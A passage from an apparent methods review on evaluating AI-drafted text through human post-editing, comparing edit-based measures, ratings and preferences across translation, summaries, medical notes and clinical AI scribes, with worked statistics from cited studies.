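With r = 0.7 and n = 60, the interval runs from 57% to 80%. But the formula wrongly treats the 60 chances to correct an error as independent. A careful editor tends to catch several errors and a hurried one tends to miss several. Suppose the ten editors corrected 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of their six errors. The average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.75, so the standard error is 1.75 ÷ √10, or 0.55. The 95% interval for ten editors is the average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, which is 2.95 to 5.45 errors out of six, or 49% to 91%. This is almost twice as wide as the first interval.

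Even this ignores differences between the errors. If all ten editors get the same six errors and one error is unusually subtle, it lowers everybody's score. The study of language models as reviewers used 145 errors and grouped its results by error to allow for this. A study with human editors can add a term for each error to the kind of mixed-effects model that researchers use for editing time.

The detection rate also helps to estimate how many finished documents still contain an error, which determines how much leftover errors reduce the work saved. Suppose 20% of the model's drafts contain one serious error and editors miss 30% of such errors. Then 6% of the finished documents still contain one. If the true miss rate could be from 9% to 51%, the share could be from about 2% to 10%, so a study that reports only the 6% makes the result look much more certain than it is.

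### Whether planted errors are realistic

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. They may also be much more common. In Biro's study, four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained an error. If only 1% of real drafts contain a serious error, people may check less carefully because they rarely find anything, and an experiment would then overstate how many errors they catch at work. But doctors could also catch more errors in practice than in a simulation, where a missed error harms no one and they don't know the imaginary patient.

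In an experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The comparison is strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the system and chose its error rate.

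Researchers can instead use natural errors, as Yamada, Song and Minder all did by having someone check the drafts. But serious errors may be rare. If one draft in 50 contains one, an expert has to check about 3,000 drafts to give editors 60 chances to correct an error. In those three studies, editors corrected more than half of the known errors, compared with a third in Biro's, but the people, texts and errors differed too much to attribute the gap to planting.

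A good compromise is to collect real errors from the model's earlier drafts and put them into new drafts. The researcher can then compare how often editors catch these errors with how often they catch any natural errors of the same kind. The collection needs updating when the model changes, especially if training may have made its errors harder to see. If the test takes place during real work, the software must restore the correct text before the document goes out.

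### Reviewing the finished text

Planted errors measure how well editors check, but they don't show how many errors remain in real documents. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare a sample of finished documents with the sources. The reviewer should work blind and not have seen the draft, because it could anchor them as well as the editor.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors had three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the same hospital stay, one by a language model and one by the patient's own doctors. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text by the patient's doctors. Senior doctors then read the patient's record and compared the edited summaries without knowing which was which. They judged that the version that began with the summary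 by the patient's doctors had fewer false statements in 26% of comparisons, and that the version that began with the model's had fewer in 9.5%. The model's summaries therefore needed fewer edits but ended up with more false statements, though most of the differences were slight and the senior doctors found the model's versions more complete.

Reviewers miss errors too, and a second reviewer can help estimate how many. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 10 ÷ ⅔, or 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so they missed about one. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

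Tracking individual errors is also better than comparing totals, because an editor who corrects five errors and introduces five new ones leaves the total unchanged. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a study of how to collect good translations, measured the change in the total number of errors after editing because it was hard to tell automatically whether the editor had fixed a particular error.

Reviewers should also record how serious each error is. Minder and colleagues gave 0 points to a neutral error, 1 to a minor one, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one. Suppose an editor corrects nine minor errors and misses one critical error. The unweighted detection rate is 90%, but the weighted rate is 26% (9 of 34 points). The weights are judgments, so a study should also report the number of errors at each level. In Minder's data, every critical error left after editing was in a single text by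 one translator, which a weighted average for the whole group would have hidden.

For medical notes, it makes more sense to weight errors by the harm they could cause. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 by how much they could harm the patient if left uncorrected. But the doctors rated only errors they had noticed, so an independent reviewer would still have to look for the rest.

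An organisation can track corrections made after the editor has approved a document, such as amendments to a medical record, and complaints from customers. Each correction should link to the saved draft, so that a reviewer can check whether the error was already there or the editor introduced it. The organisation should also record who made the correction and how long it took. Errors that nobody notices or reports will not appear in these records, so a low number of corrections is weak evidence of accuracy unless the organisation also checks a random sample of documents.

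## Whether edits are better evidence than ratings and preferences

The case for edits depends on who bears the cost of a bad draft. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A draft is useful if it takes little work to correct.
2. A rater guesses how much work that will be, while an editor does the work.
3. People guess badly about work they haven't done.
4. The edits are a good record of the work the editor did.
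5. The work a draft causes one editor is a good guide to the work it will cause other people.
6. So edits are better evidence of usefulness than ratings.

The argument depends on one meaning of "useful", so anyone who cares mainly about accuracy can reject it. It also applies only to raters who judge effort, whereas raters in direct assessment usually judge how well a translation conveys the meaning. And edits are an incomplete record of the work, since they leave out reading and thinking. Researchers have tested the other two claims, that people are bad at guessing editing effort and that one editor's work helps predict another's.

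### How well people predict effort

In *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* (2015), Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues asked six experienced translators to rate 80 sentences that Microsoft's Bing Translator, then a pre-neural system, had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators rated each sentence as needing a completely new translation, worth editing, or needing little or no change. At least two weeks later, four of the six edited the same sentences.

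All six raters chose the same group for only 13 of the 80 sentences. Their average rating correlated at 0.65 with average HTER and at 0.49 with average editing time. Moorkens and colleagues conclude that such ratings aren't a completely reliable guide to effort.

But the edits were not much better at predicting editing time than the ratings six people gave beforehand. The average HTER had a correlation of only 0.52 with the average editing time, even though both came from the same four people doing the same work. When translation students edited the sentences without seeing the ratings, the correlation between the ratings and the students' average time was again 0.49.

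Ratings correlated more strongly with HTER when they were averaged. For the four people who both rated and edited, the correlation between a person's ratings and their own HTER was between 0.33 and 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the averages. The wording of the question may also have helped, because the groups mostly described how much of the sentence needed editing, which is closer to what HTER measures than to time.

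Ratings and edits can also disagree because they measure different things. Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, studied English news sentences that a statistical system had translated into Spanish. Three professional translators had scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for how much of it needed editing. Koponen selected sentences whose average score differed greatly from the amount of editing later done.

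For 37 of these sentences, the raters thought at least half the text needed editing, but the HTER was 0.33 or less. These sentences averaged 40 words, counting punctuation, and the editors moved 24% of the words. Another 37 sentences with similar HTERs but good ratings averaged only 19 words, and the editors moved 15% of the words. Koponen also studied 35 sentences that needed more editing than the raters expected. More of the edits in these sentences only changed a word's form, such as its ending, than in badly rated sentences with similar HTERs.

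The raters may have been right about these sentences, since tangled word order is probably harder to repair than a wrong word ending. Koponen treats the ratings as a sign of mental effort, which an edit count misses. But the study didn't compare either measure with editing time, so we can't tell which was closer to the actual effort. Length may not always affect ratings, since Moorkens and colleagues didn't find that their raters rated long sentences lower.

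People can also misjudge whether drafts save them any time, as four of the *DivEMT* translators did. *Perception vs Reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014) studied 20 staff at the media organisations Deutsche Welle and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. The staff translated web articles, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing drafts from statistical translation systems. They also rated which method was faster, on a scale from 1 (editing) to 5 (translating from scratch). Five people rated each translation direction.

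| Direction | Measured productivity when editing | Perceived speed (5 = from scratch is faster) | Preferred working from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | 13.6% higher | 2.25 | 4 of 5 |
| English to German | 3.5% higher | 4.2 | 4 of 5 |
| English to Dutch | 7.9% lower | 4.75 | 4 of 5 |
| German to English | 19.2% lower | 4.0 | 2 of 5 |

On average, the staff correctly judged which method was faster in three of the four directions. The exception was English to German, where the gain was probably too small to notice. The staff were worse at judging the size of the difference. The group translating from English to Dutch was the most convinced that editing was slower, although editing slowed them less than half as much as it slowed the German-to-English group.

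Their preferences were a much poorer guide. Four of five people preferred working from scratch in the direction where editing helped most, compared with two of five in the direction where it did the most harm. The groups are tiny, but they show that people can dislike a method that saves them time. Some programmers have made the opposite mistake, believing that AI tools sped them up when the tools slowed them down.

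### Predicting editing time

Scarton and colleagues' data allow a larger test, because all five of their translators edited the same 1,047 passages from pre-neural systems. Crowd workers had already rated how well each passage conveyed the meaning, and each score was the average of about 15 ratings. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with editing time per word, ignoring minus signs.

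| Measure | Time of the same editors | Time of the other editors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Editing time per word | – | 0.61 |

For the middle column, Scarton and colleagues averaged the edits and times of all five editors. For the right-hand column, they used each editor's figures to predict the average time of the other four, then averaged the five resulting correlations.

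Edits are clearly better than ratings at predicting the same editors' time, and Scarton and colleagues recommend using edits wherever possible. But much of that advantage comes from comparing each editor's edits with that editor's own time. If an editor dislikes a perfectly good sentence and rewrites it, both the edit count and the editing time go up. The edits then predict that editor's time, even if the other four editors would have accepted the sentence in five seconds.

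Predicting other editors' time is a fairer test than predicting the test editors' own time, because it is closer to how people would use the result. A company that tries two models on a few editors can time those editors directly, so it doesn't need an edit count for that. It wants to know how much work the drafts will create for the rest of its staff.

On this test, the difference between ratings and edits nearly disappears. HTER did better than direct assessment for three of the five editors and worse for the other two. Scarton and colleagues ranked the passages by each measure, from easiest to hardest to edit. They then split each ranking at every possible point and divided the average time per word for the passages ranked easier by the average for those ranked harder. A useless ranking would give a ratio of about 1, and a better one would give a lower ratio. For predicting other editors'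 time, the average ratio was 0.64 with direct assessment and 0.61 with HTER.

Even an editor's own time had a correlation of only 0.61 with the time the others took. A perfect record of how long one person took to edit a draft would therefore still leave a lot of uncertainty about how long the next person will take. The weakest part of the argument for edits seems to be the assumption that one editor's work is a good guide to other people's.

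The comparison is also uneven, because each direct assessment score averages about 15 opinions, while each HTER in the right-hand column comes from one editor. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *k* raters are equally good and their scores have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them multiplies a single rater's correlation with the criterion by

√(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

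If *r* were 0.3, averaging 15 ratings would multiply their correlation with other editors' time by 1.7. A single rating's correlation would then be only about 0.31, compared with 0.57 for a single editor's HTER. On that assumption, one edited version is much better evidence than one rating, and about as good as the average of 15. Averaging several editors' HTERs should improve them too.

Even fifteen ratings of a translation can cost less than one edited version. Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, compared the cost of the two methods for 62 English–Spanish documents. A full round of crowd ratings cost an average of $109, including the many ratings discarded after quality checks. A professional editor quoted between $1,422 and $2,728 to edit the same documents. But this comparison assumes that nobody would otherwise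 have edited them. A translation agency whose staff correct every draft anyway gets the edits for almost nothing and would have to pay extra for ratings.

Edits may have a bigger advantage when most drafts are good. Scarton and colleagues took the 500 passages with the lowest editing time per word and counted how many were also among the best 500 by each measure. The overlap was larger for HTER and keystrokes than for direct assessment, and the gap was smaller for the 500 slowest passages. If that holds for current models, edits could be better than ratings at separating a very good draft from a fairly good one. But the edits and editing times came from the same people, and the systems are obsolete, so the check needs repeating with new drafts and other people's editing times.

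### Predicting judged accuracy

Ratings are better evidence when the criterion is how accurate people judge an output to be. In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) sampled translations from 131 systems in the 2013 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Between 15 and 80 crowd workers rated how well each translation conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. A volunteer then corrected the translation with as few changes as possible. Across nine language pairs, the correlation between HTER and the average rating ranged from 0.54 (English to German) to 0.78 (German to English). Graham and colleagues conclude that HTER is sometimes too weak to replace human judgment.

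They also showed that the choice between HTER and ratings can change which program wins a competition. WMT had tested 17 programs that predict a translation's quality without seeing a reference translation. HTER and the ratings correlated at 0.68 on that data, but the program that best predicted the ratings came fifth at predicting HTER. Another came seventh at predicting the ratings and second at predicting HTER.

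Much of HTER's reputation came from an Arabic–English test by Snover and colleagues. HTER correlated at 0.63 with the average of two human judges' scores, while the judges' scores correlated at only 0.48 with each other. Snover and colleagues concluded that people should judge translations by correcting them and counting the errors, not by giving subjective scores.

Graham and colleagues object that the test covered one language pair and only two systems, one known to be strong and the other weak. Almost any sensible measure can distinguish a very good system from a very bad one, which can inflate the correlation. They also argue that the low agreement between judges shows the judgments were unstable, not that HTER was valid.

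The objection about the two systems is weaker than it looks, because Snover and colleagues report no significant differences when they used only one system. The objection about the judges is stronger. A standard correction for the noise in their scores, which assumes that their errors were unrelated, raises HTER's correlation from 0.63 to about 0.78. Graham and colleagues averaged about 22 ratings per translation, so their results need little correction, and the correlation reached 0.78 in only one of their nine language pairs. This comparison is rough, because Snover's judges also scored fluency and none of the nine pairs included Arabic, but it suggests that the original test made HTER look better than it usually is.

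The editors' coaching also biased comparisons between HTER and other scores calculated from the same corrected texts. They had learned to keep TER low, which favoured HTER, as Snover and colleagues acknowledged. One of those other scores, HBLEU, counts the word sequences that the draft shares with its corrected version. When Graham and colleagues used editors without this coaching, HBLEU correlated significantly more strongly with ratings than HTER did for two of the nine language pairs, with no significant difference for the other seven.

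Coaching also makes edits weaker evidence of how much work a draft leaves for the person who uses it. Someone who spends several minutes on a sentence looking for the smallest possible set of changes isn't behaving like someone who needs the text. Even the coached editors left mistakes. Other annotators, who hadn't seen the drafts, changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips such as errors in verb agreement.

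Graham and colleagues show with two examples how each method can go wrong. Both are Spanish drafts with an HTER of 0 and an average rating of 43%. One translated "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought" ungrammatically, and the editor missed the error. The other translated "A straightforward man" as *Un hombre sencillo*, which is a good translation, but the raters compared it with a reference that used *sincero* ("sincere"), so they marked it down.

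A later study, *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (2018) by Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, found lower correlations for neural systems. It compared ratings and edits for 603 sentences from TED talks, which nine systems had translated from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. When the raters could see the original text, the correlation between HTER and the ratings was 0.48 for Dutch to German and 0.43 for Romanian to Italian. When they saw a reference translation instead, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.39.

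This doesn't show that neural translation has weakened the link between edits and ratings. Some sentences had only two ratings, which made the averages noisier than those of Graham and colleagues. Bentivogli and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each system, and quality probably varies less within one system than across 131 systems.

Unnecessary edits were part of the problem too. Each sentence had nine corrected versions, one for each system's draft. For about a third of sentences, a draft was closer to the corrected version of another system's draft than to its own, so the editor had changed more than necessary. Measuring each Dutch–German draft against the closest corrected version reduced the average edit rate from 30% to 24% and raised the correlation with ratings from 0.48 to 0.55. Researchers who already have several editors' corrections can do the same.

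Some disagreements between edit rates and ratings remain even when editors and raters do their jobs well. One Romanian sentence described something with no flaps, hinges or ailerons, "just a simple propeller". The Italian draft said that it had no flowers, balconies or lists. Its edit rate was only 14%, but it makes no sense to a reader and scored 28 out of 100. Another draft used masculine forms throughout a sentence about a speaker's female friends. It scored 88 because the meaning was clear, but its edit rate was 48%. The printed correction still contains one masculine form, *rimasti*, that the editor should have changed.

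Each measure does best on the criterion closest to it:

| Criterion | Direct assessment | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the editors who made the edits | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Time of other editors | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Average rating of meaning | above 0.9 | 0.54 to 0.78 |

The correlation above 0.9 that Graham and colleagues cite in their 2017 paper is between two separate rounds of ratings of the same translations. They treated ratings as the right answer, which made it very hard for HTER to come out as the better measure. Scarton and colleagues gave edits a similar advantage by using the same editors' time as the standard. High agreement between two rounds of ratings doesn't prove that the ratings are right, because two groups of raters would probably both mark down *sencillo* if they saw the same reference.

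When choosing a system whose drafts people will edit, the best of these criteria is other editors' time, and edits do slightly better by that criterion. When people will read the text unedited, the errors themselves matter more than how quickly someone could fix them, so ratings are better evidence, provided the raters can check the original.

### Reliability and style in preferences

Preferences might be more reliable than ratings, since choosing is easier than scoring. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that well-known work on training models to summarise and write had promoted preferences without evaluating their reliability.

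*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared preferences with ratings from 1 to 5 as feedback for training a neural translation system. The two formats were about equal in how well people agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. The most reliable feedback came from ratings standardised by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of their scores, so that a harsh rater's 3 may count the same as a generous rater's 4. Ratings were also easier for a model to learn from. One likely reason is that a preference doesn't show whether one draft is slightly better or far better.

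People also seem to find it hard to compare translations consistently. In the early 2010s, WMT's raters ranked several translations of the same sentence. Graham and colleagues report that agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was as low as 0.26 in 2013 and reached 0.41 in 2015. Raters who judged the same translations twice agreed with themselves only somewhat more, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.60.

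Collecting more votes reduces random disagreement, but it can't remove a shared taste for a certain style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. They extended the usual formula for preferences with terms for style. With one such term, it is

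P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × d))

Here *d* is how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and *g* is how strongly that feature is linked with winning. The full analysis covered 127,092 votes on 116 models and included formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure. For bold text, *g* was about 0.10, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. If the models were otherwise equal, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 53%. The same difference in vocabulary variety went with 17% higher odds, which would raise the chance to about 54%.

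These effects are small on a single vote, but each model tends to format its answers the same way, so they can add up over many votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the style features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. One model from the French company Mistral fell 33 places.

Bold text can make an answer easier to use, so voters who chose the answer with more of it weren't necessarily mistaken. The study also can't show that bold text caused anyone's choice, and it didn't show that the adjusted rankings match other tests of the models' abilities any better than the raw ones do. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both sets of rankings.

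Edits could help show whether the features that win votes are also useful. If people keep the bold text when they put an answer into a report, it was probably useful, and if they remove it, it gave them extra work. A long answer may win a vote because it looks thorough, then take ten minutes to cut down. To find out how often this happens, a study would have to collect votes on a set of drafts, then time other people as they edited both the winners and the losers.

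### What translation researchers use now

Translation researchers used HTER widely in the 2010s. IWSLT, a workshop on translating speech, made post-editing its standard form of human evaluation in 2013, and WMT used HTER to test programs that predict translation quality. But according to Bentivogli and colleagues, WMT adopted direct assessment as the standard for its main competition in 2017.

Cost was a strong argument against HTER, and so was the evidence that repeated rounds of ratings gave nearly the same results. Researchers also doubted some of the scores built from edits. In WMT's 2016 contest for predicting the quality of whole documents, an editor first corrected each sentence separately and then corrected the assembled document. The organisers multiplied the second edit rate by 13, a weight tuned to give a suitable spread of scores, and added it to the first. Graham and colleagues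 objected that this gave most weight to how much the sentences depended on one another, rather than to the quality of the translation. When they simulated other weights, the results of the competing programs changed greatly.

WMT has since moved away from plain direct assessment too. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two methods, MQM and ESA, as the de facto gold standards in WMT's evaluations. In both, people mark the errors in a translation. MQM annotators also record the type and severity of each error. A minor error generally counts for 1 point and a major one for 5 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). In ESA, which WMT introduced in 2024, annotators don't record the type of error, but they finish by scoring the whole translation from 0 to 100.

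Marking errors shares one advantage of editing, because the annotator has to find what is wrong, and it saves the work of writing a correction. But it doesn't measure how much work editing takes.

Annotators miss errors, just as editors do. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov and colleagues had highly skilled professional translators mark errors in translations that WMT's annotators had already checked using ESA. The translators found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. A separate set of ESA annotations included 52% of the errors the translators found. Since both sets used ESA, the difference between 21% and 52% is probably due more to who marked the errors, and how carefully, than to the method.

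## Editing effort in summaries, medical notes and code

Most of the evidence so far comes from translation, where edits are unusually easy to interpret. The source text determines what the translation should mean, the system produces a complete draft, and the editor has to deliver a finished version. Other tasks often lack at least one of these conditions.

| Task | Does a source fix the meaning? | Is there a complete draft? | Must someone finish it? |
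|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | It fixes what is true, but not what to include | Yes | Usually |
| Medical note | Partly, since the doctor adds their own judgment | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Tests fix some of the behaviour, but many different programs can pass them | Sometimes only a few lines | Yes |
| Advice from a chatbot | Often there is no source | Yes | No |

Edits depend more on the editor's own choices when the source leaves more open about what the text should say. If nobody has to finish the text, there may be no edits.

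### Summaries

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, tested whether editing a draft summary works better than writing one from scratch. They hired 72 freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication to summarise British news articles or Reddit posts. Each freelancer used one of three methods for ten texts: writing from scratch, editing a summary by Pegasus (a neural summarisation model that predates chatbots), or editing a summary written by a person. Twelve people used each method for each type of text. The editors didn't know where their drafts came from. Crowd workers then rated the finished summaries.

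For Reddit posts, people who wrote from scratch produced better summaries than people who edited. Drafts written by the posters slowed the work down, since many were badly written or included details that weren't in the post. For news articles, the ratings didn't differ significantly between the three methods. Editing Pegasus's drafts was the fastest method on average, but its lead over writing from scratch was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Lai and colleagues expect a larger study to confirm the gain.

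They suggest that drafts help people who lack background knowledge. Half of the freelancers summarising news mentioned lacking such knowledge, for example of cricket terms or British politics, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of texts also differed in style, and their drafts differed in quality. People who lack background knowledge are also less able to notice errors in a draft, such as the wrong result in a summary of a cricket report.

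The number of edits was not strongly related to the rated quality of the draft. Some people rewrote good drafts, while others barely changed bad ones. One editor ignored the drafts, another rewrote them all in a different style, and a third wrote a summary before looking at the draft. For the third editor, edit distance compares the draft with a text written almost independently of it.

This is a reason not to judge individual summaries by edit distance, but it doesn't show that edits are useless here. Edits were judged against a rating, which puts them at a disadvantage, and only one person edited each draft. Averaging several editors' changes to the same draft might reveal a relationship that one person's habits obscure.

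The time a draft summary can save is also limited, because the editor has to read the source to check it properly. The texts in this experiment averaged about 230 words, which the freelancers could read in about 40 seconds, and each summary took about 3.4 minutes in total. A 10,000-word report would take them 28 minutes to read. If writing the summary takes another 10 minutes, even a perfect draft can save no more than 10 of the 38 minutes unless the editor skips some of the reading. A study of long documents should therefore record how much of the source the editor opened and for how long, because otherwise it may count skipped checks as work saved.

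### Medical notes

After a consultation, a doctor writes a note of the patient's symptoms, the diagnosis and the plan. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) argues for judging machine-written notes by how long they take to edit. Its reasoning is that doctors have little reason to adopt a system unless correcting its notes is faster than writing their own. In the study, three doctors were faster at editing notes than writing them, though editing may have been more mentally demanding.

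In a later, larger study by the same group, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations and took notes. For each consultation, they then corrected five draft notes and listed the errors. Four drafts came from versions of BART, a neural language model that the researchers had trained on 130,000 real notes and transcripts. The doctor who conducted the consultation had written the fifth, but the editors didn't know that a person had written any of the drafts.

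| Average per note | Doctor's note | Generated note |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length | 16.9 sentences | 21.5 sentences |

The generated notes took only 40 seconds longer to correct than notes by a qualified doctor. The editors therefore probably spent most of the 136 seconds reading and making changes they would have made to almost anyone's note. The times may be lower than in a clinic, because the editors worked on five notes about the same consultation and had their own notes on the screen.

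Editing time correlated more strongly with the number of errors (Spearman correlation 0.83) than with the length of the note (0.41). Among the errors, omissions correlated more strongly with editing time (0.78) than incorrect statements did (0.60), perhaps because adding a missing symptom takes more typing than deleting a false one. One draft listed diabetes for a patient's brother instead of the mother. An editor can fix that by changing one word, but the mistake could matter more than a missing sentence about the patient's job. A hospital that chose a system on editing time alone might therefore choose one that leaves nothing out but includes some false statements.

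Moramarco and colleagues also tested automatic measures, which compare a draft with another text. The table gives the Spearman correlation between editing time and each of three such measures. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, and ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two texts share.

| Draft compared with | Levenshtein distance | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
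| Its own corrected version | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| The consulting doctor's note | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The editor's notes from listening | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Levenshtein distance did best in all three rows, surprisingly for a measure that ignores meaning. But the choice of comparison text mattered more than the choice of measure. The figures in the top row are high partly because the corrections and the times came from the same editors, and nobody can calculate these figures until the editing is finished. The figures in the middle row may be inflated too, because the doctor's note was itself one of the five drafts, so its distance from the comparison text was zero, and it was usually quick to edit. In the bottom row, Levenshtein distance was only slightly better than counting the draft's sentences, and the other two measures were worse.

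The doctors often disagreed about which notes took longest to correct. Moramarco and colleagues ranked each doctor's editing times so that differences in overall speed would not count as disagreement. Agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. Some doctors documented everything, while others wanted only the most important facts.

Even with a recording, the doctors couldn't always agree on what the note should contain. An experienced clinician checked two of the human-written notes that the editors had marked as containing errors. The editors were right about the first, which stated that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, because the patient had mentioned only one child. In the second, they had marked conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred from what the patient said. An addition that would usually be a mistake in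 a translation may be a diagnosis in a medical note. Medical studies should therefore ask the doctor who saw the patient to do the editing, or at least have several doctors edit each note.

### Reading time and writing time

A draft can cut typing but add reading, so it helps to measure them separately. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) did so for doctors at the University of California San Diego. In 2023, 52 doctors volunteered to try a language model that drafted replies to patients' messages. The researchers randomly chose 25 to start immediately and 27 to start three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered as a further comparison.

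The doctor saw the patient's message with a draft reply and clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". Reading time ran from opening the message to that click, and reply time from the click to sending the answer. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

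Before receiving drafts, the group that started first had a median reading time of 26 seconds and a median reply time of 70 seconds. A 21.8% increase in reading time adds about 6 seconds, and a 5.9% decrease in reply time saves about 4. For a typical message, the drafts therefore saved no time overall, although measuring only reply time would have shown a saving.

These figures probably understate how much a draft affects the replies that start from it, because the analysis also included replies that doctors wrote without using the draft. Researchers can separate the two cases simply by logging which of the two buttons doctors click. They can also use the log to measure how often doctors discard drafts and how long they spend reading the ones they discard.

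The click doesn't perfectly separate reading from writing, though, since a doctor may choose the draft quickly and read it carefully afterwards. It also doesn't record how much of the draft the doctor kept. In one example, the draft told a patient with a sore elbow that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

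Later studies have found similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many doctors felt the drafts reduced their workload.

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note from it, have done better. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, 238 doctors in 14 specialties used Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or neither. Over two months, Nabla's scribe reduced the time doctors spent in their notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Microsoft's scribe reduced it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

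Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If it made no difference to the other visits, a 9.5% overall reduction would mean a reduction of about 32% in the visits where they used it. This estimate is rough, because doctors probably chose the visits where they expected Nabla to help most.

In two comparisons of AI scribe users with non-users, documentation time fell in both groups. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that it fell by about 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds without a scribe. Without the control group, Nabla's effect would have appeared to be 41 seconds instead of 23. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that the time spent on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, a difference of only 12 seconds per note.

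A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger benefit. Researchers gave an AI scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three waves of 22, and compared those who had it with those still waiting, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality. The scribe's maker didn't fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

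Studies without random assignment cover far more clinicians. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes one that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference only weakly suggests that some of the time saved on notes went into other work in the record.

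The measured saving also depends on which working time researchers count. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that using scribes was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation time per patient, a 28% reduction, but the study counted only time during the shift. If doctors left some of the checking until after their shift, the true saving is smaller. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2% in a simulation of primary care. But doctors spent extra time reviewing and editing the generated note, and the total encounter was not significantly shorter.

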